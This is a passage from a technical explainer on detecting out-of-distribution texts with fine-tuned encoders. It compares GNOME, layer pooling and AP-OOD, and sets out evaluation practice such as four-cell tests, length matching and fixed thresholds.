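- RecAdam is a training algorithm that penalizes moving the weights away from their pre-trained values. The penalty fades as training goes on.
- A faster-learning head means a learning rate ten times higher for the classifier than for the encoder, so that the classifier does more of the adapting.
- Linear probing followed by fine-tuning trains the classifier on the frozen encoder first, then trains both together.

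The last method should help because the classifier's class vectors are no longer random when the encoder starts to train. The classifier already gives many correct labels a high probability, so the loss changes the embeddings and the encoder less. The table shows mean FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance.

| Training method | Background shift | Semantic shift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.90% | 70.68% | 50.29% |
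| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.95% | 33.89% | 57.42% |
| RecAdam | 78.39% | 33.13% | 55.76% |
| Faster-learning head | 76.18% | 31.63% | 53.90% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.26% | 41.59% | 50.92% |

RecAdam and the faster head slightly improved results under both background and semantic shift, but most of the damage remained. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning improved results by about 21 points under background shift and worsened them by about 8 under semantic shift. Going back to the pre-trained encoder, with no fine-tuning, improved and worsened them by 51 and 37 points respectively. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning therefore lost less for each point gained, but its overall mean was no better.

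### Averaging the scores of two encoders

Chen and colleagues then proposed a score called GNOME, which leaves fine-tuning as it is and brings back the original encoder. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the class means and the covariance of the ID training texts twice, once from pre-trained and once from fine-tuned embeddings.
2. Compute both squared Mahalanobis distances for each ID validation text, and record the mean m and standard deviation s of each distance.
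3. For a new text, compute both distances, subtract the recorded mean from each and divide by the recorded standard deviation.
4. Average the two results.

$$g = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Suppose the distances of familiar texts average 750 with a standard deviation of 60 for the pre-trained encoder, and 800 with a standard deviation of 200 for the fine-tuned one. A blog post about politics has distances of 990 and 800. Its standardized scores are 240/60 = 4 and 0, so its GNOME score, the average of the two, is 2. If the two distances vary independently, the GNOME scores of familiar texts have a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the post lies 2.8 standard deviations above their mean.

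Without standardization, the post's average distance would be 895, compared with a mean of 775 for familiar texts. The standard deviation of that average is about 104, so the post would be only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Ordinary variation in the fine-tuned distance would hide most of the evidence from the pre-trained distance.

(Chen and colleagues justify this step by saying that the lengths of the embedding vectors differ between encoders. That can't be the reason for the Mahalanobis distance, which stays the same if every embedding is multiplied by a constant. What matters is how much the distances vary among familiar texts.)

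The next table compares GNOME with each encoder alone. Its last two rows use OOD texts from other tasks.

| Test | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background shift | 29.90% | 80.95% | 36.88% |
| Semantic shift | 70.68% | 33.89% | 36.12% |
| Mean of both shifts | 50.29% | 57.42% | 36.50% |
| Other tasks, trained on SST-2 | 35.79% | 48.82% | 26.02% |
| Other tasks, trained on 20 Newsgroups | 0.01% | 15.75% | 0.01% |

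GNOME is slightly worse than the better encoder on each shift, but much better than the worse one. Its mean is about 8 points lower than that of the margin-based loss, the best training method in the same comparison. When SST-2 was the training data, GNOME beat both encoders on texts from other tasks, presumably because each distance provided evidence that the other lacked.

Individual results again varied widely around the averages. Under background shift, GNOME accepted only 0.04% and 8.24% of the OOD film reviews, but it accepted 53.36% of the Wikipedia comments when trained on tweets and 85.88% of the tweets when trained on Wikipedia comments. The last figure is 12 points higher than with the pre-trained encoder alone, so adding the fine-tuned score made detection worse. GNOME also accepted 64.81% of the texts from the held-out NewsCategory topics, about 7 points more than the fine-tuned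 encoder did.

An ablation supports standardizing the distances. Without this step, FPR95 rose from 36.88% to 44.00% under background shift and from 13.02% to 20.52% on texts from other tasks, but fell from 36.12% to 33.32% under semantic shift. These changes suggest that the fine-tuned distance dominated the unstandardized average. Combining the two embeddings instead of the scores raised FPR95 under semantic shift by about 20 points.

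GNOME runs each text through the original encoder as well as the fine-tuned one, so it needs a second forward pass, and the developer has to keep a second model and a second set of means and covariances in memory. The benefit comes from the different features, not from the extra computation. Combining two fine-tuned RoBERTa models with different random seeds gave a mean FPR95 of 56.09%, and combining five gave 55.35%, barely below the 57.42% of a single model.

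GNOME also had the lowest mean with two other encoders, 50.98% with BERT-base and 44.92% with RoBERTa-large. No study seems to have tested it on a current large embedding model.

### Why an average can dilute the evidence

The blog post's scores of 4 and 0 average to 2, so including the fine-tuned score halves the evidence that the post is unusual. The detector still flags the post if the threshold is below 2. If the two scores are independent and Gaussian for familiar texts, a threshold of about 1.16 on the average accepts 95% of those texts. But if the post is an unusually typical politics text, its fine-tuned score might be −2. The average would then be 1, and the detector would miss the post at that threshold.

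A developer can instead give each encoder its own alarm and flag a text when either one goes off. The combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the separate rates:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

If two alarms each wrongly flag 2.5% of familiar texts, together they wrongly flag at most 5%, however strongly their scores are correlated. The combined rate is 4.94% if the scores are independent and 2.5% if the alarms always flag the same texts. In the second case, the developer can lower both thresholds until the combined rate on validation texts reaches 5%. The validation set must be large enough to set these thresholds. SST-2 has 872 validation texts in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, so a threshold that flags 2.5% of them depends on only about 22 texts.

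For Gaussian scores, an alarm threshold of 1.96 gives a 2.5% false-alarm rate. The table shows how the two methods treat four texts.

| Text | Pre-trained score | Fine-tuned score | Average (threshold 1.16) | Separate alarms (threshold 1.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post on politics | 4 | 0 | 2, flagged | Flagged |
| Very typical politics text from a blog | 4 | −2 | 1, missed | Flagged |
| Newspaper's science article | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1, missed | Flagged |
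| Science post on a blog | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, flagged | Missed |

Separate alarms are better when one score is high and the other isn't, but averaging the scores is better when both are slightly high, because it combines weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues came close to testing separately calibrated alarms when they replaced the average of the two standardized scores with the larger one. This is the same as having two alarms with one shared threshold. It did slightly worse than the average in all three settings, raising FPR95 from 36.88% to 38.33% under background shift, from 36.12% to 37.90% under semantic shift, and from 13.02% to 14.01% on texts from other tasks. A shared threshold can let one encoder cause most of the false alarms, which separate thresholds would prevent.

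Separate alarms are useful mainly because they show what kind of novelty is present. If only the fine-tuned alarm goes off, the text is probably about something new but comes from a familiar source. If only the pre-trained alarm goes off, the topic is probably known but the source or style is unfamiliar. A text that sets off both is probably unrelated to the task.

At the usual 95% threshold, the pre-trained detector flagged 27% of CLINC150's unknown requests, which differ from the known ones mainly in meaning. The detector fine-tuned on IMDB flagged 52% of SST-2 reviews, which belong to the same two classes as IMDB's.

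Some novel texts will get past both detectors. On the held-out AGNews topics, the pre-trained detector caught 12.4% of articles and the fine-tuned one caught 35.9%. Even if they never caught the same article, together they would catch only 48.3%, and with a 5% false-alarm rate each, they could wrongly flag up to 10% of familiar articles. These misses fit the warning in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the features of familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Adding a second encoder helps only if familiar and novel inputs overlap less in its features.

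### Pooling over tokens and layers

A single fine-tuned encoder may still contain much of the information that GNOME gets from the original one. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the start marker's vector from the last layer with an average over all n tokens and all L layers:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{l,j}$$

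Here h is the vector of token j after layer l. The encoder computes all these vectors anyway, so the method needs no second forward pass.

The layers differ because fine-tuning changes the upper ones most. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the representations of training texts moved during fine-tuning on Amazon reviews and found much larger changes in the upper layers. An average over all layers therefore includes many features still close to their pre-trained state.

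Chen and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa-base and the Mahalanobis distance to detect texts from other tasks, with a mean FPR95 of 17.42%. Averaging over tokens alone lowered this to 14.82%, averaging the start marker's vector over layers lowered it to 13.26%, and averaging over both tokens and layers lowered it to 3.12%. Probes trained on the embeddings also recovered more information about surface form, with accuracy rising from 48.6% to 91.3% for predicting sentence length and from 74.9% to 88.4% for detecting swapped words.

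The study also tested the two kinds of shift separately. Both papers report the same AUROC for the fine-tuned baseline on SST-2 and CLINC150, so the next table can compare their methods directly.

| Training texts | OOD texts | Fine-tuned baseline | All tokens and layers | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.699 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| NewsCategory | Held-out classes | 0.834 | 0.838 | 0.755 |
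| CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.968 |

Pooling recovered nearly all of the ability to detect IMDB reviews without weakening the detection of new classes, while GNOME lost 0.079 on the news topics. On texts from other tasks, pooling had an FPR95 of 10.67% with SST-2 as the training data, compared with 26.02% for GNOME. With 20 Newsgroups as the training data, GNOME was slightly better, at 0.01% compared with 1.35% for pooling.

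This makes pooling the more attractive default for encoders like RoBERTa, but the evidence on background shift is limited. The SST-2 and IMDB reviews differ greatly in length, which is the property the probe recovered best. With customer reviews as the OOD texts, AUROC rose only from 0.755 to 0.823. The gains on new classes were 0.004 and 0.003, so pooling preserves sensitivity to new meaning but barely increases it.

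In a pre-trained encoder, pooling instead shifts the balance towards detecting new classes. When Chen and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the first and last layers, the pre-trained detector's mean FPR95 over both shifts fell from 50.29% to 41.77%, while GNOME's fell only from 36.50% to 35.89%. This cut GNOME's advantage from about 14 percentage points to about 6.

Jelenić and colleagues use a model's inner layers to score novelty without needing its training data, which is useful with a third-party model. Their score measures how much a layer's output would change if its input changed slightly, which tends to be less for familiar texts. With RoBERTa trained on SST-2, the score was better than the Mahalanobis distance at detecting Yelp reviews, an unfamiliar source, with an AUROC of 0.627 compared with 0.594. It was worse at detecting new meaning in held-out 20 Newsgroups classes, with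 an AUROC of 0.616 compared with 0.720.

### Learning which tokens to weight

A plain average over tokens can hide an anomaly completely. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example in which each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each novel text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the novel texts from the familiar ones.

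Their 2026 method, AP-OOD, learns the weights instead. It has a number of learned vectors w, and each one produces its own weighted average of the token embeddings z:

$$\bar z_w = \sum_s a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}$$

A larger β puts more weight on the tokens that match w best. The method pools all the training tokens in the same way to get a reference value for each w. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the text's values and these reference values. With β = 0, every token has the same weight. If there is also one vector per dimension and the texts have equal length, the score becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

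In the toy example, let w be (1, 1) and β be 1. The two tokens of a familiar text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the pooled value along w is 1.93. Both tokens of a novel text have a dot product of 0, so their pooled value is 0. The squared difference is about 3.7, so the two kinds of text are now easy to separate.

On the BBC summarizer, AP-OOD lowered mean FPR95 over four OOD collections to 4.67%, compared with 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.84% for the best of the other methods. On translation, the mean was 70.37%, compared with 77.08% for the best alternative, so the detector still accepted most of the OOD texts. AP-OOD adds little computation. For a batch of 32 texts, it took 6.6 milliseconds, while the encoder took 28 milliseconds and writing the summaries took about 35 seconds.

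The summarization and translation tests do not hold out a topic from the training source, so they cannot show whether the detector responds to new meaning or to unfamiliar form. Hofmann and colleagues also chose the number of vectors and the value of β by how well the detector recognized general web text as OOD, even for detectors trained only on ID texts. This may have favoured settings that make the detector react to a text's source.

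### Which detector suits which system?

The choice depends on what the system should do with a known class in an unfamiliar form. If its classifier remains accurate on other sources, as the film-review classifier did on Yelp, the detector should reject only new meaning. The fine-tuned distance is then the better starting point, and the developer can allow it the full 5% false-alarm rate. It will still flag some familiar topics from other sources, so the developer should measure how often this happens.

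Rejecting any unfamiliar text makes more sense when mistakes have serious consequences or accuracy drops on new sources. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on all OOD texts is more conservative than answering wherever the model is likely to be right. Pooling over all layers detects unfamiliar text with the least compute, and GNOME is an alternative when a second forward pass is practical.

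Separate alarms are useful when a system can respond differently to each. If a text sets off only the fine-tuned alarm, the newspaper could send it to an editor, who decides whether the classifier needs a new section. If only the pre-trained alarm goes off, the system could keep the classifier's label and have someone check the labels on a sample of such texts. It could reject texts that set off both. The alarms can also have different false-alarm limits. If missing a new topic is the more serious mistake, the newspaper could allow 4% false alarms for the fine-tuned alarm and 1% for the pre-trained one, and the total would still be at most 5%.

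## How can one check that a detector responds to meaning?

A detector can do very well on a benchmark by reacting to source or length, because novel texts often differ from the training texts in those respects as well as in meaning. To find out what a detector responds to, a developer needs test texts in which meaning and surface form change separately.

### The four-cell test

The newspaper's detector can meet four kinds of text. The table shows what it should do with each if it responds only to meaning.

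| | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | Newspaper article on politics: accept | Blog post on politics: accept |
| New class | Newspaper article on science: flag | Blog post on science: flag |

The developer compares each of the other three cells with the newspaper's articles on known topics. AUROC should be close to 1 for the two science cells and close to 0.5 for blog posts on politics, because a detector that ignores form should score those posts about the same as newspaper articles on politics. On many benchmarks, an AUROC of 0.9 for the blog posts on politics would count as a success. If the system has to reject unfamiliar sources, the target for that cell becomes 1, but the developer still needs to see its AUROC separately.

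*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed this goal for images, where a detector should catch new classes but tolerate changes in the appearance of known ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) follows the same rule, so it still counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution if dogs are one of the classifier's known classes.

### Two detectors with the same average

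Suppose that for two detectors, A and B, the scores of familiar articles on known topics follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For detector A, a new class raises the mean score by 2 and an unfamiliar form raises it by 0.25. For detector B, the two effects are the other way round. The effects add up, and the spread stays the same. A difference of δ between two means then gives an AUROC of

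$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Both detectors use a threshold of 1.64, which accepts 95% of familiar articles on known topics.

| Text | Should it be flagged? | A: AUROC | A: flagged | B: AUROC | B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, unfamiliar form | No | 0.57 | 8% | 0.92 | 64% |
| New class, familiar form | Yes | 0.92 | 64% | 0.57 | 8% |
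| New class, unfamiliar form | Yes | 0.94 | 73% | 0.94 | 73% |
| Average AUROC | | 0.81 | | 0.81 | |

The two detectors have identical averages, but detector B misses 92% of the newspaper's science articles. A benchmark with only far-domain texts would not show this difference either, since both detectors score 0.94 on those.

Comparing the two middle cases directly is more informative. The chance that a newspaper's science article scores higher than a blog post on politics is 0.89 for detector A and 0.11 for detector B.

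*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) made this comparison with images, using photographs of new objects, collected in the same way as the training photographs, and sketches of known objects. All nine scores had an AUROC between 0.263 and 0.464, averaged over 13 networks, so they tended to rate the sketch of a known object as more novel than the photograph of a new one. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.648 when the known objects appeared in ordinary photographs, but only 0.307 when they appeared as sketches.

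Text detectors can differ in the same way. In tests by Arora and colleagues, classifier confidence detected held-out news topics better than perplexity did (AUROC 0.789 against 0.602), but perplexity was better at detecting IMDB reviews as OOD texts when the training data was SST-2 (0.979 against 0.662). Averaging over the two tests favours perplexity (0.79 against 0.73), even though it barely detects new topics.

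### Choosing the new classes

A single held-out class can be unusually easy or hard to detect. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) held out five banking intents chosen because they resemble known ones. For example, asking when a bill is due was held out, while asking for the amount was a known intent. A RoBERTa classifier trained on five examples per intent flagged 78.4% of the held-out banking requests as unknown, compared with 97.0% of requests from outside banking. Its accuracy on known intents was 83.8% in both tests. A detector's result on new classes is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows how close those classes are to the known ones.

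*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) has a better design for measuring this variation. On each of four datasets, it draws ten random class splits with 25% of the intents known, ten with 50% and ten with 75%. But its main results are averages over all 30 splits, so they don't show whether a method fails on some of them.

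### Matching source and length

The new classes should come from the same source as the training data. Text length may still differ between classes. For example, a newspaper's science articles may be longer than its sports reports.

Suppose 80 of 100 familiar texts are short and 20 are long, while 20 of 100 novel texts are short and 80 are long. A detector that only checks whether a text is long has an AUROC of 0.80. The developer can expose this by length matching, which means sorting the texts into length bins, drawing equal numbers of familiar and novel texts from each bin, and computing AUROC on the texts drawn. Here that leaves 20 short and 20 long texts in each group, and AUROC falls to 0.50.

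Length can also make a detector look worse than it is. Arora and colleagues tried scoring each text by its total probability, without dividing by length. With IMDB as training data, AUROC on the much shorter SST-2 reviews was near zero, because a long text is almost always less probable than a short one. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, reached 0.969 on the same pair. More test data would not have fixed the near-zero AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues, for a related task, that a property affecting both the score and the label shifts AUROC consistently in one direction and can favour one method over another.

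Researchers can control for length when they build some test texts. Arora and colleagues appended 25 to 200 words to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia text for some reviews and online comments for others. If both groups get the same number of words, they differ in background but hardly in length or sentiment.

*ImageNet-OOD* adds a quick check with an untrained network. The network has learned nothing about any class, so a detector built on it should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The detectors did score about 0.5 on new classes, but they scored well above 0.5 on blurred images, which means they were responding to the blur itself. The result is harder to interpret for text, because even an untrained encoder gives different words different vectors. If such an encoder separates two groups of texts well, the groups differ in something as simple as length or vocabulary, but vocabulary may reflect the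 topic.

### Rewriting the style and keeping the meaning

A developer who has no blog posts on politics can have a language model rewrite newspaper articles in a blog's style. Someone then has to check that the rewrites mean the same thing as the originals, and embedding similarity is a poor way to do that.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test set of 500 rewrites. For each source sentence, one rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another stays closer to the original wording but contains an error, such as saying that a president had lunch with the other president's wife instead of with the other president. Cosine similarity between embeddings had a correlation of 0.01 with human ratings of how well the content was preserved, while Llama 3 70B, prompted with the intended style, reached 0.82.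 On older collections of rewrites, the correlations were similar, at 0.62 for cosine similarity and 0.64 for Llama, probably because the successful rewrites there also stayed close to the original wording.

Filtering rewrites by embedding similarity would also make the test circular. It would discard the rewrites that the encoder places far from the originals, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

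Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, uses a paired version of the test. Each original text has a style-only rewrite and a near-copy with one altered fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. A small current embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. Length accounts for some of this result, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. No one checked the rewrites for accidental changes of fact.

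For a novelty detector, the near-copy would have to belong to a different class from the original, since an article about beryllium is still a science article. The developer could then check whether the novelty score rises more for the near-copy than for the rewrite.

The test also needs unrelated texts, because an encoder can become less sensitive to style partly by making the embeddings of all texts more similar. After Adeola trained the model to prefer the rewrites, the average similarity between versions of a text in different styles rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But when the model searched a collection for other versions of the same text, the share of correct results fell from 98.8% to 88.4%.

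### Fixing the threshold and the score direction

The developer should set the threshold on ID validation texts and keep it fixed across tests, because a deployed system has to use the same threshold for similar and unrelated unknown texts. Zhang and colleagues instead tuned it on a mixture of known and unknown requests, separately for each type of unknown request. On credit-card requests, their RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on known intents was 64.5% when the unknown intents in the test were similar to the known ones and 81.2% when they were unrelated.

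A fixed threshold can still produce different false-alarm rates at different lengths. Suppose a score is an average over tokens that vary independently, and its mean doesn't depend on length. For texts a quarter as long, the score's standard deviation doubles. A threshold that flags 1% of the long texts is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for those texts, but only 1.16 for the short texts, so it flags 12.2% of them. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives this 12.2% figure for detectors of machine-written text. The mean of real scores can also change with length. In one of the paper's tests, a threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token texts flagged only 1.0% of 10-token texts. Setting a separate threshold for each length restored the rate to about 5%.

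The direction of the score also has to be fixed in advance. On sentence pairs built around antonyms, the perplexity detector of Arora and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.045, because these pairs repeat many words and repetition makes a text more probable under a language model. Reversing the score would turn this near-total failure into an apparent success, since for any score s

$$\text{AUROC}(-s) = 1 - \text{AUROC}(s)$$

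Reversing the score therefore gives 0.955. But if the developer picks the direction after looking at the test labels, this result shows only whether the score separates the two groups. Before deploying a detector, the developer has to decide which end of the scale means "novel". The developer can use separate labelled examples to choose the direction, but then the method is no longer trained on ID texts alone.

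### Saghir's test of length and direction

Saghir applied both controls to detectors built on small language models. The detectors had to spot spam, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and jailbreak prompts. Each was fitted only on ordinary texts, which served as the ID data, and a higher score always meant a more novel text. For length matching, Saghir used up to ten bins and averaged over five random draws.

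One detector, Input-D²H, adapts a score designed to find hallucinations in a model's answers. It measures how spread out a text's token vectors are and how much the text's representation changes between layers. The table shows AUROC on the spam data for this score, two other adapted scores, and the Mahalanobis distance on Saghir's nine layer-to-layer features.

| Score | All lengths | Matched lengths |
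|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Distance on nine features | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 |

When texts were matched by length, the score that had been best became the worst. Before matching, the spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the ordinary ones. On jailbreak prompts, matching lowered Input-D²H from 0.836 to 0.455. The score's response to length may not account for the whole drop, because matching also changes which texts are in the test. For the nine-feature distance, only 30% of the spam data remained after matching, so the matched results provide little information about very short or very long messages.

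Length doesn't explain why the nine-feature distance ranked hate speech backwards, because the hateful and ordinary texts already had similar lengths. The distance had an AUROC of 0.444, compared with 0.644 for the labelled classifier on the same features. The gap was similar for toxic conversations (0.457 compared with 0.656), although the distance's score is also compatible with chance.

Comparing the classifier with a novelty detector isn't fair, since a novelty detector has no labelled examples of what it must detect. But the classifier's result shows that the features contained some useful information. Reversing the distance would have given only 0.556, so the wrong direction explains only part of the problem. Reducing nine features to a single distance also lost information.

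### Why a more distant group can look more familiar

Compared with the ordinary texts in the hate-speech data, the novel group had a more distant centre, which raised its average squared distance by 0.38, but a tighter spread, which lowered it by 2.08.

A small example shows how a tight spread can reverse the ranking of individual texts. Suppose there is one feature, with a reference mean of 0. Six familiar texts lie at −4, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 4, and three novel texts lie at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The novel group is centred at 2 and the familiar group at 0, but only two of the six familiar texts are closer to 0 than the novel texts are, so distance from 0 has an AUROC of 2/6 = 0.33. A classifier trained on labels can learn that novel texts lie to the right and score texts by position instead. Each novel text lies to the right of four familiar ones, so the classifier's AUROC is 4/6 = 0.67.

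Moving the novel points away from their centre until both groups have the same spread puts them at about −1.6, 2 and 5.6. The AUROC of the distance then rises to 10/18 = 0.56. The same change to the real features raised AUROC on hate speech by about 0.10. Saghir uses this adjustment only for diagnosis, because it requires knowing which texts are novel.

It doesn't always work as a diagnosis either. With equal spreads, the toxic comments in a collection of online comments had a larger average squared distance, but AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488. A few very distant texts can raise an average without changing most of the pairwise comparisons that make up AUROC.

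The tests on that collection are also a good example of fixing choices in advance. The first test gave an AUROC of 0.478, with a 95% interval that included 0.5. Saghir then fixed the features, direction and sample sizes before computing features for a larger test set. The AUROC on that set was 0.467, with an interval of 0.448 to 0.487. Saghir reports the two results separately.

Saghir chose the nine features from 21 candidates using labelled development data, but repeating the selection without each task's labels did not change the direction of any of the four results. The tests covered only models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. The distance also ranked spam and jailbreak prompts in the right direction.

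An ordinary nearest-neighbour score on averaged final-layer embeddings can have the same problem. On toxic conversations, its AUROC was 0.302, even further below chance. The same kind of score worked well on news topics, with an AUROC of 0.924 when world news was the ID class and sport was the new one. Developers therefore have to test for a reversal, although these results give no reason to expect one on every new class.

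### What to report

Showing that a new training method makes a detector respond to meaning requires results for all four cells before and after the change, including the far-domain results even if the developer cares only about new topics. In tests by Chen, Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning RoBERTa on labels moved the miss rates for the two kinds of shift by 37 and 51 points in opposite directions, so their mean changed by only 7 points.

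An evaluation should report AUROC, the share of texts flagged at the fixed threshold, and results before and after length matching. It should also report how many texts are left after matching, since a result based on 18 texts per group, as in one of Saghir's jailbreak tests, is very uncertain.

Accuracy on ID texts shows whether improving the detector made the classifier less accurate. Ideally the developer reports the classifier's accuracy both on all ID texts and on only those the detector accepts, because a detector can raise the second figure by rejecting familiar texts that are difficult to classify.

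Evaluations should report variation across random seeds separately from variation across class splits. Repeating the training with new seeds shows how stable the result is for one choice of classes, and changing the split shows whether the gain extends to other new classes. For splits, the difference within each split is more informative than two averages. Suppose AUROC on five splits is 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.66 before a change and 0.65, 0.72, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.70 after it. Detection improves on every split, by 0.02 to 0.04. The means, 0.72 and 0.75, obscure this consistency because their difference is small compared with the standard deviation across splits, which is about 0.09.
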